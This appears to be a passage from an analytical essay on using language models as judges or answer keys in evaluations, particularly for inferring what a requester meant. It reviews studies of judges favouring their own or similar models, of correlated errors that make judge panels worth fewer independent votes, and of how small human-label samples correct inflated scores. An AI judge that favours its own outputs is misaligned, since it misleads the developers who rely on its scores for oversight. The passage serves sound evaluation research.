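When a study treats a model's predictions as the answer key, no system can score higher than one that matches them perfectly. A system that finds a relevant document the judge missed therefore loses marks for it. A better model released later will disagree with the old judge more often than a copy of that judge would, so it will score lower.

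Soboroff accepts that human answer keys also have this limit, since no system can score better than the key it is graded against. If the programmer supplies the key, a perfect score means the system always identified what she wanted, and nobody needs to measure anything better. If a model supplies the key by interpreting her error message, a perfect score means only that the system matched that model's interpretation.

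Soboroff makes an exception for judges that have more information about relevance than the systems they score, for example from human judgments on the same topics. A judge given the programmer's note fits this exception well if the tested model is given only her message. Bing's judge fits it at least in part, because searchers' labels determined its prompt and it had descriptions of their needs.

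The usual reply is that a flawed judge can still rank systems correctly. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 812 pairs of queries and legal documents from Brazil's federal audit court that four expert auditors had already judged. The models rated documents as more relevant than the experts did, and agreed with them only fairly to moderately (κ of 0.32 to 0.53). Yet rankings of 15 search systems based on the models' judgments often closely matched those based on the experts', with a Kendall's τ above 0.90 on measures that reward putting the best documents first. The rankings were less reliable on simpler measures, such as the share of relevant documents in the top ten. The experts were also outside annotators, since the queries came from frequent searches on the court's website, and the researchers had rewritten some of them.

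Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of model-generated labels from eight teams and found a similar pattern. Many of the sets produced consistent rankings of search systems, but some contained much higher labels than others.

Rankings become less reliable among the best systems, as Soboroff's argument predicts. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, cite an experiment in which τ fell to about 0.51 for the top 20 systems alone. They also had models highlight the useful parts of Wikipedia articles, to check whether the models reached correct judgments for the right reasons. The models often chose different passages than the human assessors did, especially when only a small part of a long article was relevant. The researchers conclude that models can greatly reduce human work but can't replace human assessors.

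In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions with known answers to test how a judge's own accuracy limits its evaluations. They replaced the answer key with one model's answers and scored the other models against that key. Each judge overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones, because it couldn't credit correct answers to questions it had gotten wrong.

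### When the judge makes the same mistake as the model

The less accurate models gained because they often made the same mistakes as the judge. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

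Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how a model's similarity to a judge affects the score the judge gives it. Nine judges marked various models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers calculated similarity by comparing the answers that the model and the judge each gave to multiple-choice versions of the questions, correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy.

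Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because better models also resembled the judges more, but it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

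A judge is most similar to the model it is judging when it scores its own answers. It may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends comparing the judge's score with a separate "gold" judgment of the answer's quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a panel of other judges for this purpose. In its tests on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. Judges also favoured answers from another model in their own family by about the same amount.

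Hiding the models' names did little to prevent this bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judges could see which model wrote each answer. Removing the scoring instructions did not weaken it either. A judge may recognise its own style even without names, and *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

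The bias varies widely, and some judges rate their own answers lower than other judges do. According to *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers to one set of difficult prompts ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings. Using a judge from another company avoids the most obvious problem, but similarity between models may still matter. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never lets a judge score its own output but still has to check for favouritism within model families, and Goel's results suggest that similarity matters beyond families too.

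These findings are only suggestive about intent, because the studies tested factual knowledge and the quality of answers. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models scoring student essays also agreed with each other more than with people, but that finding concerns how strictly they marked. The closest evidence on what people meant comes from the speech recordings, where models' ratings of emotion matched outsiders' ratings better than the speakers' own.

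Shared mistakes may well be at least as common with intent as with factual questions. A model that gets a factual question wrong could in principle have known the answer. But when a request leaves out the requester's purpose, even a very capable model can do little more than assume what most people would mean, and a capable judge reading the same request will probably assume the same thing. Better models should make fewer careless misreadings, but they will still lack the information the requester left out.

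### A model that is right 70 times and scores 94

Suppose 100 people send similar requests, and 70 of them mean "fix this" while the other 30 mean "tell me what changed". A model that always assumes the more common meaning is right 70 times.

Now a judge decides what each person wanted and marks the model right whenever the model agrees with it. The judge reads the 70 common requests correctly but misreads 24 of the 30 rarer ones in the same way as the model, so it reports a score of 70 + 24 = 94. The table adds two better models. The one in the middle row recognises half of the rarer meanings, both among those the judge reads correctly and among those it misreads.

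| Model | Right according to the requesters | Right according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Always assumes the common meaning | 70 | 94 |
| Recognises half of the rarer meanings | 85 | 85 |
| Recognises every meaning | 100 | 76 |

The judge ranks the three models in the reverse of the correct order. A developer who used its scores to choose a model, or to train the next one, would end up with a model that ignores the rarer meaning.

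Adding judges that make the same 24 mistakes leaves the score at 94. Adding judges whose mistakes are unrelated would not help either, because voting corrects mistakes only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and these judges are usually wrong on the rarer requests. If each judge has an 80% chance of misreading any rarer request, a majority vote among three will misread about 27 of the 30 and give a score of 97. A majority vote among nine will misread more than 29 and give a score over 99.

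Real panels also contain fewer independent opinions than they appear to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with this formula:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

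Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap. The task was inference between sentences, and the answer key was a majority vote of outside annotators, so the exact numbers may not carry over to intent. But the formula applies to any panel, and reading the same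 short request is an obvious reason for judges to make the same errors.

A fairly small sample of requester labels would reveal the mistake in the invented case. Suppose the 100 requests are typical of a much larger log, and a researcher asks 50 randomly chosen requesters what they wanted before they see a reply. About 35 of them will report the meaning the model assumed. The model's estimated accuracy is then 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 57% to 83%, far below the judge's 94%. Some requesters will misreport what they wanted, but only a great many such errors could produce a gap this large.

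The researcher can also use the sample to correct the judge's score. If the judge marks the model right on 47 of the 50 requests and the requesters mark it right on only 35, the judge's score is 24 percentage points too high. Subtracting 24 points from the judge's score of 94% on the whole log gives 70%.

In this case, the judge adds very little to the 50 labels. It reduces the estimate's margin of error from about 13 points to about 12, which saves the researcher about seven interviews. A better judge would save more, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the judge is no more capable than the model it scores, no method of correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A study that would need 200 requesters without a judge would still need at least 100 with such a judge.
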